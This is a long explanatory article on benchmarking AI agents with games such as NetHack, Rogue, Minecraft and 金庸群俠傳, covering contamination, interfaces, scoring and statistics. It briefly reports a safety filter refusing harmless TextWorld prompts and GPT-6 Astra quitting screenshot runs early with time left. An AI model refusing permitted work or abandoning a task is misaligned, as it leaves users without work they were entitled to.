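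CrucibleBench is a larger attempt, a text world with 12 rooms and 14 items in which the player has to win over the inhabitants within 50 turns. In one run, GPT-5.4 found a signet ring in a barracks, returned it to the captain of the Watch and earned a recommendation on turn 14. The first phase tested 13 models in 650 runs for $99.59, so testing on a custom world doesn't have to be expensive.

Custom games are hard to keep secret. CrucibleBench published all 650 transcripts, which lets anyone check the results, but future models may train on the worked examples in them. James described the rotating chamber publicly in several posts before any agent had finished the game. A custom game is therefore least likely to be in a model's training data the first time someone uses it, and comparisons between this year's models and next year's are most at risk of being skewed.

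A tester can also withhold the rules, as ARC Prize does in ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small, original puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that Claude Opus 4.7 spotted a mirror rule in one game almost immediately, but in another it invented a theory about a timer and kept acting on it. GPT-5.5 had more trouble settling on any theory. A model could also pass an early level for the wrong reason and carry the mistake into the next one, so ARC Prize warns against taking early progress as proof of understanding.

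GPT-6 Astra has since nearly solved this test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% and used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The best models can now work out the rules of a short, unfamiliar game. A long role-playing game also requires them to remember what they have worked out and use it hours later, and the failure on the cliff in Wishbringer was closer to a failure to do this.

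### Checking for contamination

The easiest way to check what a model already knows about a game is to ask it before it plays, for example for a map, the solution to a puzzle or the next line of a walkthrough. In *Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro*, Migdał looked for such knowledge of Baba Is You, a popular puzzle game in which the player pushes words around to change the rules. He found no sign that the models knew the solutions in advance, unlike on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Four models still solved 14 of the 15 levels in the game's second stage. A game can evidently be popular without models having memorised it, possibly because written solutions to grid puzzles are awkward to record and follow.

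Migdał does not explain how the check worked. Even if it found no sign of prior knowledge, that would be weak evidence, because a model may fail to recite a solution when asked but recognise the right move once it sees the room. A correct answer also does not prove that the score depends on that knowledge, because a model can answer a question about a game correctly without using the answer in play, as GPT-4o's deaths from rotten food showed.

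The record of play is better evidence, because recall and discovery tend to look different in it. James wrote that an immediate solution would have been suspicious, but the Claude Opus 5 agent formed three wrong hypotheses about the magnifying glass, wasted seven turns on it and nearly left behind the lantern it needed. It solved the rotating chamber partly by luck, because it turned the crank to test a mistaken idea about a lock, walked off to look, and noticed on the way back that a passage had opened.

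Fumbling of this kind makes it unlikely that the agent was following a memorised solution from start to finish. The agent may still have vaguely remembered similar puzzles, and its written reasoning may leave out where an idea came from. A fast solution does not prove cheating, because a good enough player would also solve the puzzle quickly. As models improve, it will become harder to tell skill from memory by how smoothly they play.

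The tester can also change the game and see whether the score falls. Renaming the objects, moving the rooms or changing a puzzle's answer would defeat a player who relies on a walkthrough. NetHack does some of this automatically by building new levels for each seed. *lmgame-Bench*, which uses six popular games, also includes measures against contamination. The card ban in EBR-bench worked in a similar way, although it was not meant as a contamination check. Epoch AI reran several other leading models without the card and found no significant drop in their scores.

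If the score falls, the tester still has to show that the new version is no harder than the old one, ideally by having people play both. If it doesn't, the model may still be drawing on general knowledge that applies after the changes. Moving the rooms of Zork I makes a memorised route useless, but a model that remembers what the wrench is for will still look for one.

None of these checks covers answers that reach an agent during the game. Under the instructions for *jy-crpg-bench*, the agent may not go online for walkthroughs or code or read other conversations, and it must keep its files in one new folder. Instructions don't block access, so a tester would still need to check what the agent opened. James checked for a less obvious leak, in which one part of the harness passes hints or solutions to another. Some testers deliberately allow outside help, as Kenny did for the NetHack win by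 letting the agent read the game's source code. Such results are legitimate, but they measure something different from scores achieved without outside help.

### Whether obscurity tests anything except training data

A low score on an obscure game may only mean that no company has trained a model on anything like it. Epoch AI partly accepts this explanation, saying that focused training could plausibly improve performance on Earthborne Rangers and that AI companies have probably not prioritized such games. If the explanation is right, EBR-bench measured a gap in the training data that a company could close in a few weeks if it chose to, and the result is weak evidence about whether models can learn.

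But the test was designed to find this gap. Epoch AI uses Earthborne Rangers as a stand-in for a new job, where an employee must learn unfamiliar tasks from experience. A model that needs its developer to train it on each new task cannot do that, however good it becomes after the training. The people in the comparison group had the same number of playthroughs to learn the game, and some of them had not played it before either.

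The objection is stronger against a single score than against a gain from practice. A model may do badly on its first playthrough because it is unfamiliar with this kind of game. If it plays ten times, takes notes and still does no better, as happened in July, unfamiliarity is a poor explanation, because the playthroughs supply the missing experience. October's gains of two to five objectives are more encouraging than a high first score would have been, although a company could have produced some of them by training its model to take better notes in other games.

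## How the screen and the keys reach the model

A low score on an unfamiliar game can also come from the interface, the part of the harness that shows the game to the model and sends its choices back. One harness sends a picture and accepts arrow keys, so the model has to spot the staircase and steer the hero to it. Another sends the words "stairs down, far northeast" and accepts the command "go to the stairs". A model that does well with the text may not be able to find the staircase in the picture.

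### Ways to show a game and ways to act

A tester has to choose how to show the game to the model and how the model enters its actions. Each choice divides the work between the model and the harness.

| Format | What the model has to do | What the harness does for it |
|---|---|---|
| Shown as a raw image | Read the text, recognise objects and judge distances | Nothing |
| Shown as a character map | Work out positions from rows of symbols | Recognises the objects |
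| Shown as a prose description | Understand the description and keep its own map | Reads the layout |
| Shown as values from the game's memory | Decide what the numbers mean for the next move | All perception, and sometimes the discovery of hidden facts |
| Played with single keys | Steer every step and work through every menu | Nothing |
| Played with batches of keys | Predict the result of several presses | Nothing, but the model makes fewer decisions |
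| Played with small named actions, such as "attack the second enemy" | Choose a legal and sensible move | Finds the right button or key |
| Played with routines, such as "go to the stairs" | Choose a goal | Finds the route and walks it |

A character map is already text, but a language model receives it as one long string, which can make the layout hard to follow. NetHack's screen is 80 columns wide, so the square below the hero comes about 80 characters after the hero's own. Terminal games usually print only the parts of the screen that have changed, along with codes that move the cursor, so a model given this raw output would have to reconstruct the screen itself. iwhalen's harness for Rogue reads the game's terminal output and can convert it into a complete screen before passing it to the model.

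Someone has to decide what to include in a prose description. Infocom's writers did this for their own games, but for NetHack the harness programmer does it. BALROG sends the character map as well as a description, and its image mode adds a picture. Values read from the game's memory are exact, and testers who run Pokémon often get the player's position this way, but memory can contain more than a player is meant to know. In 金庸群俠傳, for example, a harness could read the hero's hidden morality score at any time, whereas a player has to look into a mirror in one particular house to see it.

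The choice of commands also affects which mistakes a tester can see. The text world in CrucibleBench's *Old Worlds for New Agents* has only seven types of command, so a tester can immediately spot an action the model has made up. The Center for AI Safety's text adventures accept ordinary English, so the model chooses its own wording. A model that misunderstands a game played with raw keys still presses valid keys, so the tester may need to watch the recording to notice that nothing is happening.

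*Game-TARS* (2025) argues for raw keyboard and mouse input. Named actions require someone to define a new set of commands and write new code for every game, while key presses and clicks work in any program. But a model that clicks inaccurately may fail before its planning makes any difference.

### From the opening room to the compass

*jy-crpg-bench* gives the agent raw images and accepts key presses in return. The 1996 DOS version of 金庸群俠傳 runs unmodified in an emulator on a server, and the agent plays it by sending web requests. Each agent gets its own emulated machine, with the hero already created and standing in a small room.

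One request presses a key, or several in order, and waits for the screen to settle. A separate request returns a picture of the screen, so the agent decides how often to look. Looking after every press doubles the number of requests. If the agent looks too rarely, it can miss the dialogue in which the game gives its objectives, because any key advances a conversation, including the movement keys in a batch.

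The picture is 320 by 200 pixels, with all text in Traditional Chinese. The game draws its world at an angle, so the hero moves along diagonals. On the number pad, 7 moves the hero up-left, 9 up-right, 1 down-left and 3 down-right. The arrow keys work too, but the up arrow moves the hero up and to the right. The developer says agents get lost mainly because they think in terms of arrows. No single key moves the hero straight across the screen, so the agent has to alternate two diagonals.

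The agent's brief in the opening room is to question a character called 軟體娃娃 (Software Doll), search the chest by walking into it, and find the doorway. The doorway leads to a large outdoor map that connects all the smaller scenes. From there, the agent must go south to the house of 南賢 (Nan Xian), who gives the hero the compass.

The brief lists the hero's home at coordinates (357, 235) and Nan Xian's house at (388, 325). If each step changes one coordinate by one, the walk takes at least 121 steps. The developer recommends sending four to six presses per batch, because any presses after a blocked one are wasted. If the agent sends five at a time and looks at the screen after each batch, it needs about 50 requests. At 26.1 seconds per request, the slowest reply time in D20 Bench's list, the walk alone would take longer than the 20 minutes that one edition allows. Holding a key down makes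 the hero walk continuously and would save many requests if the way is clear.

Several things can go wrong on the way:

- **A change on the screen may not be movement.** The reply to a key press states whether the screen changed. A hero who walks into a tree still turns or fidgets, and the server reports a change. Only a reply of "no change" is reliable, and it means that the hero is blocked. The camera also follows the hero, who stays in roughly the same place on the screen, so the agent has to compare the scenery. One step shifts it by about an eighth of the screen. Four presses in one direction should therefore shift it by half a screen.
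- **Two keys can cancel each other out.** An agent that alternates two diagonals to move straight ahead can end up bouncing between two tiles if one direction is blocked, while the server keeps reporting changes. The developer got through a forest by pressing a single direction repeatedly.
- **A closed building looks like an open one.** Each building has one entrance tile, and the walls around it can look just as passable. An agent that cannot get in does not know whether it missed the tile or the building is still locked.

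The screen doesn't show the hero's location, so agents also walk in longer circles. The developer suggests writing down a short phrase for each screen and comparing new screens with the last several, since a loop may pass through a few places before it repeats. The rules let the agent write and run files in its own folder, so a capable agent could write a script to detect blocked steps by comparing screenshots. The test therefore partly measures whether an agent thinks to build itself a better interface.

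Once the hero has the compass, the agent can open the item menu, see the hero's coordinates as numbers, and check them against the list of places in the brief. Before then, on the walk to Nan Xian's house, the list gives the agent only a direction and a rough distance. Most buildings are now unlocked, so an agent that still cannot enter one has probably missed the entrance.

The brief leaves the agent little to discover in the opening. A player in 1996 would have had the handbook, but not the warnings, which come from the developer's own play through the same interface, or the coordinates, which come from community guides. A run that ends soon after the compass therefore mostly tests whether the agent can follow written directions while reading a small, cluttered picture. The cryptic part begins later, when the agent has to find Jin Yong's novels and work out whom to recruit. To measure how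 much the help matters, a tester could run the same model with and without it, as the Center for AI Safety does with Infocom's hint booklets.

The time limit also means that the result reflects both judgement and speed, because time spent thinking leaves less for exploring. An agent cannot extend its run, and a new session starts again in the opening room. A careful agent may still do better than a hasty one, because wrong turns waste time too.

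The benchmark's public catalogue lists each run's model, its rate of actions and how it ended. The *jy-crpg-bench* website also has fields for milestones and for how often the agent pressed each key. Of these, milestones are the most useful measure of progress, because an agent could have a high rate of actions while only moving back and forth between two tiles for 20 minutes.

### The same fights with two interfaces

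Even with the recording, it can be hard to tell whether an agent failed in 金庸群俠傳 because it planned badly or because it could not control the hero. Running the same fights through two interfaces helps to separate these causes. *StarBench* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this with *Honkai: Star Rail*, a modern turn-based role-playing game in which a team of four characters fights monsters. On each turn, a character can use a basic attack, which earns the team a skill point, or a stronger skill, which uses one up. Each character also has a special attack that takes time to charge.

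With direct control, the model received a 1920 by 1080 screenshot and had to answer with the pixel coordinates of its target and a key to confirm the action. With tool-assisted control, it named a character, a move and a target, and the harness clicked for it. An object detector, trained on about 400 labelled images for each fight, found the target on the screen. Text-recognition software also transcribed details such as each character's health and the remaining skill points. In a third version, the model could name its moves but did not get this written information.

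Each model fought five bosses eight times. These are its wins out of 40:

| Model | Direct control | Named moves only | Named moves and written information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 13 | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 13 | 30 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Ten people, from beginners to players with over 200 hours of experience, won 94% of these fights on average. A program that chose legal moves at random through the tool-assisted interface won 2 of 40. With direct control, the models often clicked on parts of the scene that were not buttons or targets. The game then used its default target, and the team kept making basic attacks on the leftmost enemy. GPT-4o mini could therefore choose moves well enough to win 90% of the fights but could not carry them out through the screen.

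The written information added more wins than the named moves did. Without it, the models misread or missed small text and sometimes forgot to heal a character whose health was low. The zeros show that an interface can hide nearly all of a model's ability to play, but they are not a guide to what models can do now, because these models date from 2024 and newer ones read screens better.

Tool-assisted control also made the game less demanding. *Honkai: Star Rail* has an automatic mode that follows simple rules, such as using most special attacks as soon as they are ready. Zhang and colleagues compared it with the people and the models in three other battles, scored on points or speed. In one, the automatic mode scored 7,120, GPT-4o mini 7,246 and the people 7,560. In another, it scored 3,202, close to the people's 3,240 and above GPT-4o mini's 2,804. If simple rules score nearly as well as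 people, a good score with tools is weak evidence of planning.

The models could also ask one question before a fight and receive a short answer drawn from wikis and guides. This option had no clear benefit for total wins, which rose from 30 to 34 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell from 36 to 32 for GPT-4o mini. Zhang and colleagues report that asking helped, but they compared each fight with the one before it. In the boss fights, models tended to ask after a loss, and a player who has just lost is likely to do better next time anyway.

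### Seeing and acting separately

StarBench did not test models that received written information but did their own clicking, so it cannot show how much the information alone would help. Testers can separate the effects better by changing one part of the interface at a time. *lmgame-Bench* has a harness with perception, memory and reasoning aids that testers can switch on and off. *LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026) varied what the model saw and how it acted in Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building. The game normally runs in real time, but in this comparison it paused while the model generated its response. The tasks were eight stages of survival play, from collecting wood to killing a dragon, and the score was the percentage of checkpoints reached.

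Claude Opus 5.5 had these average scores:

| | Keyboard and mouse | Named actions |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 38.4 | 32.6 |
| Text | 38.6 | 81.0 |

Neither text nor named actions helped Opus 5.5 on their own, but together they more than doubled its score. With screenshots, the model still had to give the pixel coordinates of the block or animal it wanted to act on, so a command such as "mine this block" didn't help if the model pointed at the wrong block. StarBench's named actions helped even without text because the detector found the target for the model.

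The pattern varied by model. GPT-6 Astra scored 15.8 with screenshots and keys, 27.7 with text and keys, and 75.7 with text and named actions. GLM-5.3-flash gained 23.7 points from text and almost nothing more from named actions. When using the keyboard and mouse, Opus 5.5 scored 55.8 with screenshots plus a written summary of the hero's condition, which was better than with either screenshots or text alone. The screenshots evidently contained useful information that the text left out. Each model played each stage only once per setting, so small differences mean little. The tools that provided the named actions also kept a map and notes, so some of the gain from named actions may come from better memory.

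Astra's low scores with screenshots have another cause: it stopped playing early. It ended all 16 of its screenshot runs on these stages, paused and unpaused, with most of the time left, and stated in its final messages that it had not reached the goal. Xie and colleagues found that when it kept playing, it got about as far as the other models. *jy-crpg-bench* tries to prevent early stopping by telling every agent to keep playing whatever problem it meets.

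Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026) also found in *GameWorld* that named actions do little to help a model that works from screenshots. They tested five models on 170 tasks in 34 browser games, pausing the game during each reply. Each model played once with raw keyboard and mouse controls and once with named actions such as "move left". Average progress differed by less than two percentage points for every model. In a game where "move left" means pressing one key, naming the action saves the model very little work.

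Routines that cover many steps make a much larger difference. Xie and colleagues also gave the models commands that find a path, gather a batch of materials, craft an item and all its parts, or fight the dragon. These tools could also report objects hidden behind walls. With screenshots and keys, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 21.0 on the survival stages and Opus 5.5 scored 38.4. With the routines and the game paused, they scored 95.5 and 94.1, so the routines removed the gap between the models that the test was supposed to reveal. On 20 maps made by players, with mazes, puzzles and jumping courses, the routines gave DeepSeek no advantage, as it scored 18.8 with them and 20.3 with the smaller named actions. The programmers had written the routines for survival play, and on the other maps the model had to solve most of the problems itself.

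## Turning play into a number

The simplest score for NetHack would be the share of games an agent wins, but that is zero for nearly every agent tested. To compare agents, testers have to give partial credit for games that end in death or at a cut-off. They can score an agent by the game's own points, the gold collected, the deepest level reached, the milestones completed, or an estimate of how likely a person in the same position would be to win. Any of these measures can rank a worse player above a better one.

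### Points, depth and milestones

NetHack awards points for killing monsters, finding gold, identifying objects and reaching deeper levels. New monsters keep appearing on every level, so an agent can keep collecting points near the top of the dungeon. The ICLR blog post *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* reports that many agents built to maximise points stay on the easy levels and make no progress towards winning. An agent that maximised points perfectly would never win, because winning ends the game and it could then score no more points.

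Good players may avoid fights. According to NetHackWiki's *Experience level*, a hero who gains experience levels fights better but also meets harder monsters. Some players therefore kill as little as they can, which lowers their score.

*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) reports results in which points and depth rank two agents differently. A small model, Qwen-3.5-4B, averaged 335 points and a deepest level of 1.5 after being trained to raise its points using the game's basic commands. Without this training, but with ready-made routines such as "explore" and "descend stairs", it averaged 216 points and a deepest level of 2.5.

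Depth is easy to understand and, unlike points, has an upper limit. But it rewards recklessness, because an agent that rushes down every staircase or digs through floor after floor with a pick-axe keeps the credit for the deepest level it reaches, even if the hero dies on arrival. A careful player still collecting armour on level 4 scores lower despite having a better chance of winning. An agent can also gain depth in the Gnomish Mines, which go down past level 10 but are a side branch that doesn't contain the Amulet.

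Milestones can measure progress other than depth, and they show how far a typical game gets. In Cupiał and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 with the routines reached dungeon level 4 in 84% of its games and the Gnomish Mines in 47%. With basic commands, it reached each in 3%. But the Mines are optional, so a good player may skip them, and a confused one may enter by taking the wrong staircase.

A list of milestones also needs weights, and usually they all count equally. Crafter, a small survival game, has 22 achievements. Collecting a sapling counts as much as collecting a diamond, which requires an iron pickaxe and therefore a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron. An agent can score fairly well by unlocking the easy achievements without planning that far ahead.

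The choice of measure affects how large an improvement appears, as well as the ranking. Across 14 models, Cupiał and colleagues found that replacing basic commands with routines multiplied average points by 3.8, average depth by 2.4, and BALROG's progression score by 2.9.

### An estimate of the chance of winning

Paglieri and colleagues designed the progression score because in-game points track progress so poorly. They took a set of recorded human NetHack games and worked out, for each dungeon level, what share of the games that reached it went on to end in ascension. They did the same for each experience level. A hero at dungeon level 1 and experience level 1 gets 0%, and a winner gets 100%. For any other game, the formula is:

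progression = max(D(d), E(x))

Here d is the deepest dungeon level the hero reached, and x is the highest experience level. D(d) and E(x) are the percentages of human games that were won after reaching those levels. The agent's score is the higher of the two percentages.

*NetHack Progression Metric*, a short guide to the code by BartekCupial, one of BALROG's lead researchers, gives one value from each curve, 30% for dungeon level 15 and 33% for experience level 12. The 2024 results imply another value, near the bottom of the scale. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the best single game that year, reaching dungeon level 3 and experience level 4. Its five games averaged 0.48%, and the published standard error fits only if the other four scored zero, so this game scored about 2.4%.

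These values are enough to compare an agent that dives with one that gains levels first:

| | Diver | Leveller | Hero who does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest dungeon level | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| Highest experience level | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Percentage from depth | 30% | At most 2.4% | 30% |
| Percentage from experience | At most 2.4% | 33% | 33% |
| Progression score | 30% | 33% | 33% |

The diver's 30% overstates its chance of winning. People who reach dungeon level 15 win 30% of the time partly because they have usually gained experience and good equipment on the way. A hero at experience level 4 lacks their health and fighting skill, and will probably die within a few turns. The human data describe a typical person at that depth, but an agent that plays very differently from people can get there without the strength on which the estimate depends.

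The leveller is in less danger but has shown no ability to survive deeper down. Because only the maximum counts, a hero who does both scores no more than the leveller, despite being in a much better position than either of the others. A player who stays shallow and avoids gaining levels scores low on both curves, even with excellent equipment. Carrying the Amulet back up through the dungeon adds nothing to the score until the hero wins.

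The score is still harder to inflate than in-game points, since picking up gold doesn't raise it and killing weak monsters raises it only by raising the experience level. It also has a natural scale, with small values for the opening levels, where most human games end in defeat.

ICLR Blogposts calls the approach principled and useful for evaluation, but too sparse to train an agent on. It proposes counting every new map square the hero sees. Level 1 has a finite number of squares, so an agent cannot keep finding new ones there forever. Used to measure skill, though, the count would favour an agent that explores every dead end over one that finds the stairs quickly.

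### BALROG's six environments

NetHack is the hardest of BALROG's six environments. The others are shorter, and three of them give no partial credit. Paglieri and colleagues got these results in 2024 from models that received text only:

| Environment | What the agent does | Score for one game | Best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | Follows instructions in a grid world, such as fetching a key | 0 or 100 | 77.6 (GPT-4o) |
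| Baba Is AI | Pushes words around to change the rules of a puzzle | 0 or 100 | 43.9 (Llama 3.2 90B) |
| TextWorld | Explores rooms, cooks and finds treasure by typing commands | Share of subtasks | 42.1 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Crafter | Gathers materials, makes tools and tries to survive | Share of 22 achievements | 33.1 (GPT-4o) |
| MiniHack | Completes short tasks under NetHack's rules, such as mazes and fights | 0 or 100 | 15.0 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
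| NetHack | Plays the full game | Progression score | 1.57 (o1-preview) |

Every model used the same simple agent, which saw the last 16 observations and had no tools, so differences in score are easier to attribute to the model. The leaderboard also accepts new agent designs, so a reader comparing two models has to check that both entries used the standard agent.

The main score reported for most models is the average over the six environments, which is a poor measure of NetHack performance. If an agent raised its NetHack average from 1.57% to 20% and its other scores stayed the same, its overall score would rise by only about three points, and a few more successes in BabyAI could raise it by the same amount.

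A model can also score zero for reasons unrelated to how well it plays. Google's interface flagged the TextWorld prompts as unsafe, although they contained nothing dangerous, and often returned no answer. Paglieri and colleagues recorded scores of 0% for both Gemini models on TextWorld.

Those zeros make the published comparison of text and images misleading. TextWorld has no pictures, so the average with images covers only the other five environments. Gemini 1.5 Pro appears to improve from 21.0 with text to 25.8 with text and images. Leaving TextWorld out of both averages gives a fairer comparison:

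| Model | Text only, five environments | Text and images, same five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.9 | 22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.8 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 30.5 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.2 | 25.8 |

Gemini's gain nearly disappears. GPT-4o and Llama did much worse with images, and Claude did somewhat better. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that Claude's training on computer use may have helped, since it also involves choosing actions from screenshots.

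In NetHack, almost every score was close to zero. Models often walked up the stairs on the first level, which takes the hero out of the dungeon and ends the game at once, even though most of them answered correctly when asked what those stairs do. A game that ends this way scores 0%, and so does one in which the hero survives for a thousand turns without leaving the first level or gaining an experience level. A tester would learn a lot from the difference between these games, but the progression score does not record it.

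### What five games can show

In 2024, o1-preview had the best NetHack average, 1.57%, with a standard error of 0.40. The standard error estimates how much an average would vary if someone repeated the test with new games. It equals the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by the square root of the number of games, which was five here. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, playing with images, averaged 1.16% with a standard error of 0.42.

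To check whether o1-preview was really better, compare the difference between the averages with the standard error of that difference:

- Difference: 1.57 − 1.16 = 0.41
- Standard error of the difference: √(0.40² + 0.42²) = 0.58

The difference is only 0.7 standard errors, and with five games on each side it would need to be about 2.3 to pass the usual 95% test. The 95% interval for the true difference runs from about −0.9 to 1.8 points, so the results are consistent with a clear lead for o1-preview, no lead, or a lead for Claude.

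The same problem affects a stronger claim by Paglieri and colleagues, that reasoning notably improved o1-preview's score, bringing it close to three times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's with text alone. Claude averaged 0.58% with text, with a standard error of 0.52, and o1-preview scored 0.99 percentage points higher. That difference is 1.5 times its own standard error of 0.66, so ten games are too few to establish that reasoning helped, though it may well have.

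If the scores kept the same spread, each model would need to play about 40 games for a difference of 0.41 to equal two standard errors. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, each would need about 80 games. That is far fewer than the 1,000 games Küttler and colleagues recommend, but 16 times as many as BALROG used.

These calculations are approximate because so many games scored exactly zero. Several models have a published result of 0.00 ± 0.00 because all five of their games scored zero. The ± 0.00 understates the uncertainty, since an agent that scores above zero in 45% of its games would still score zero in all five about one time in twenty.

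### Why permadeath makes scores vary

Suppose a hero has a 20% chance of dying on each level, however deep it is. The hero clears four levels on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. In roughly half the games the hero dies before clearing three levels, and in about one in nine the hero clears ten or more. The agent is equally skilled in all of these games, but the results vary this much because one unlucky fight can end a game early.

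In Pokémon, a lost battle usually only delays the player, so good and bad luck partly cancel out over hundreds of battles. A NetHack score can depend on a single event, so luck evens out less within a game, and the tester has to average over many games.

Human players show the same pattern. Roguelike Gallery's *Statistics of Early Roguelikes* (2015) describes five years of games on a public server for Rogue and its relatives. Most games ended either in a quick death on the first three levels, with under 500 points, or later, usually around level 8 with about 1,000 points. When scores fall into two groups like this, an average of five games depends heavily on how many got past the first three levels.

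### The average and the best of several

A tester can also report the highest score among k attempts, known as best of k. This shows how far the agent got when things went well, while the average estimates how it will do in the next game.

Best of k rises with the number of attempts even if the agent never improves. If one game has a probability p of reaching some score, the chance that at least one of k independent games reaches it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A result that an agent achieves in 10% of games will appear at least once in 41% of sets of five games and 98% of sets of 37. A hypothetical hero with a 20% chance of dying on each level would clear four levels on average, but the best of five games would average nearly ten.

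*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest-scoring NetHack episode released on the BALROG leaderboard reached 20.61%. It was the best of five independent games by GPT-6 Astra. If BALROG's scoring curves rise steadily, the hero reached neither dungeon level 15 nor experience level 12.

The record of 20.61% is more than eight times the best single-game score of 2024, about 2.4%, so progress has been large. Comparing the record with o1-preview's average of 1.57% would exaggerate that progress, because the record is a maximum. It also applies only to play under the leaderboard's conditions, since GPT-6 Astra has won the whole game with a different harness.

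The number of attempts also matters when comparing records. Glyphbox, a NetHack harness with aids such as automatic exploration, reached 12.56% with GPT-5.2 in the best of 37 games. GPT-6 Astra scored higher with far fewer attempts and less help, which makes its lead more convincing than the gap between the two best scores alone.

The formula also requires independent attempts. In Fox and colleagues' main NetHack test, where PRO-LONG's best episode reached 40.8%, an agent plays the same dungeon five times and can learn from earlier deaths. A rise in its best score reflects both luck and learning, so they compare PRO-LONG with an agent that has the same five attempts but no complete log of them.

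Cut-offs can also change the result. Cupiał and colleagues stop a game after 5,000 steps, or after 150 steps without progress, while Fox and colleagues allow 20,000 actions. A slow, careful player may still be healthy at 5,000 steps, and would get a higher progression score if allowed 20,000 actions.

### Gold in ten minutes

Rogue-Bench scores a shorter game by the gold the hero collects. iwhalen runs Unix Rogue 5.4.2 with its gameplay unchanged. Each player on the leaderboard gets ten minutes and five attempts, all on seed 0, and the ranking uses the highest score. Rogue-Bench's *Leaderboard* lists these results from May 2026:

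| Player | Best score | Average score | Average deepest level | Average keys pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rog-O-Matic | 923 | 510 | 5.8 | 4,783 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 213 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 1.2 | 143 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 3 | 1.2 | 98 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 2 | 1.8 | 240 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 346 |

Rog-O-Matic, an old hand-written bot, leads by so much that it ranks first whether bots are compared by average or maximum score. Even so, its scores in five games on the same dungeon ranged from 254 to 923. The maximum tends to rise as more games are counted. When games are drawn at random from those five, the average score is 510 for one game, and the average best score is 683 for two games, 796 for three and 923 for all five.

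The order among the language models means very little. DeepSeek comes first because of one game, and it scored zero in three of the other four. Claude and Gemini would lead a ranking by median score with 5 each, and DeepSeek would have 0. Kimi would lead a ranking by depth. It reached the second level in four of its five games but often without gold, while Claude stayed on the first level in four games and picked up 6 gold in each of them.

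The scores are nine-tenths of the gold collected, rounded down, so 6 gold becomes a score of 5. Ten of the 25 language-model games ended with exactly 6 gold. Since every game used the same seed, this gold probably came from the same small pile near the start, and much of the ranking depends on which models happened to walk over it. Using several seeds would make the results depend less on one dungeon.

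The time limit also makes speed matter, which a turn-based game is supposed to prevent. All five of Claude's games ran out of time after 59 to 77 decisions, or roughly one decision every nine seconds. Rog-O-Matic's games ended by themselves, and the start times suggest that most took two minutes or less. The harness also stopped 12 of the 25 language-model games because the hero had stayed in one place for 50 turns.

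The leaderboard describes Rog-O-Matic as slightly better than human experts, which is hard to confirm from five games. Its median score on the leaderboard was 465. Roguelike Gallery reports that a median of about 700, with one win in about 60 games, once counted as excellent play, and that the best players on its own server had medians around 1,200. But later versions of Rogue are harder, so neither human figure is directly comparable.

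iwhalen calls the leaderboard experimental and has tested only small models, with a basic harness. The results show that these models could barely start a game of Rogue under those conditions. They give no indication of how GPT-6 Astra or another leading model would do, and a score of 5 instead of 0 is no evidence that one small model plays better than another.

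## Memory and tools over thousands of turns

Claude Haiku 4.5 made fewer than 80 decisions in each of its Rogue games, so a model could reread the whole game before every move. A long game of NetHack produces far too much text for that. Fox and colleagues allow up to 20,000 actions per game. If one screen and the hero's inventory take about 1,000 tokens, the record of a game that uses every action comes to 20 million. The basic agent in their tests can read about 250,000 tokens at a time, or roughly the last 250 screens. A larger context window would help only partly, because testers pay for every token the model rereads and models tend to make more mistakes as the text grows.

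### Ways to remember a long game

Suppose the hero passes a mirror on an early level and could use it against Medusa many levels later. Whether the agent can still find the mirror depends on what information the harness saves and how the model retrieves that information.

| Method | What the model can still read | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the latest turns | Recent screens, word for word | Everything older, including the mirror |
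| Summarise older turns | A short account of the whole game | Details that seemed unimportant at the time |
| Let the model write notes | Whatever it chose to record | Anything it did not expect to need |
| Have code track the map and items | The facts a programmer chose to track | Everything else, and accuracy when the tracking fails |
| Log everything and search it with code | Any past screen | Nothing from the record, but the model has to think of searching for a mirror |

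Fox and colleagues describe a trade-off behind most of these methods. Saving less makes important details easier to find, but it also discards some details that only later prove important. A complete log keeps everything, but its entries can go out of date. For example, it may still list a mirror on level 2 after a monster has picked it up.

Tracking by code can go wrong in a similar way. NetPlay, the 2024 agent that chose from ready-made skills, used a program to record the objects on each level. Jeurissen and colleagues found that the program did not detect when an object disappeared underneath a monster. In one game, the hero's pet took a dagger, but the program kept listing it, and the model repeatedly tried to pick it up even though the game reported that nothing was there.

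### Ready-made skills

NetPlay's memory held 500 tokens, less than a page of text. It contained game messages, errors and the model's thoughts, but no earlier screens, and the oldest entries dropped out first. Many games ended because the agent got stuck and the testers stopped it after ten model calls in which no game time passed. For example, the agent would try to walk past a shopkeeper, NetHack would show a prompt to confirm an attack, and the agent would decline and try again. The memory may not have covered all ten calls.

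Jeurissen and colleagues also tested NetPlay in small custom levels, where precise instructions made a large difference. Asked to hit a statue with a wand, it succeeded in only one of five attempts. It usually failed because it stood on the statue and zapped itself. It succeeded in all five attempts when told to stand beside the statue and aim. They suggested that future agents should look up their most successful past interactions for guidance, so that people would not have to write the instructions.

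Fox and colleagues report that Glyphbox, from January 2026, combined pathfinding and automatic exploration skills with several kinds of memory. It kept a sliding window of recent turns, hid old observations and let the model take notes. Its best score was 12.56%, but it used a much newer model than NetPlay did, so it is unclear how much the notes or the pathfinding helped.

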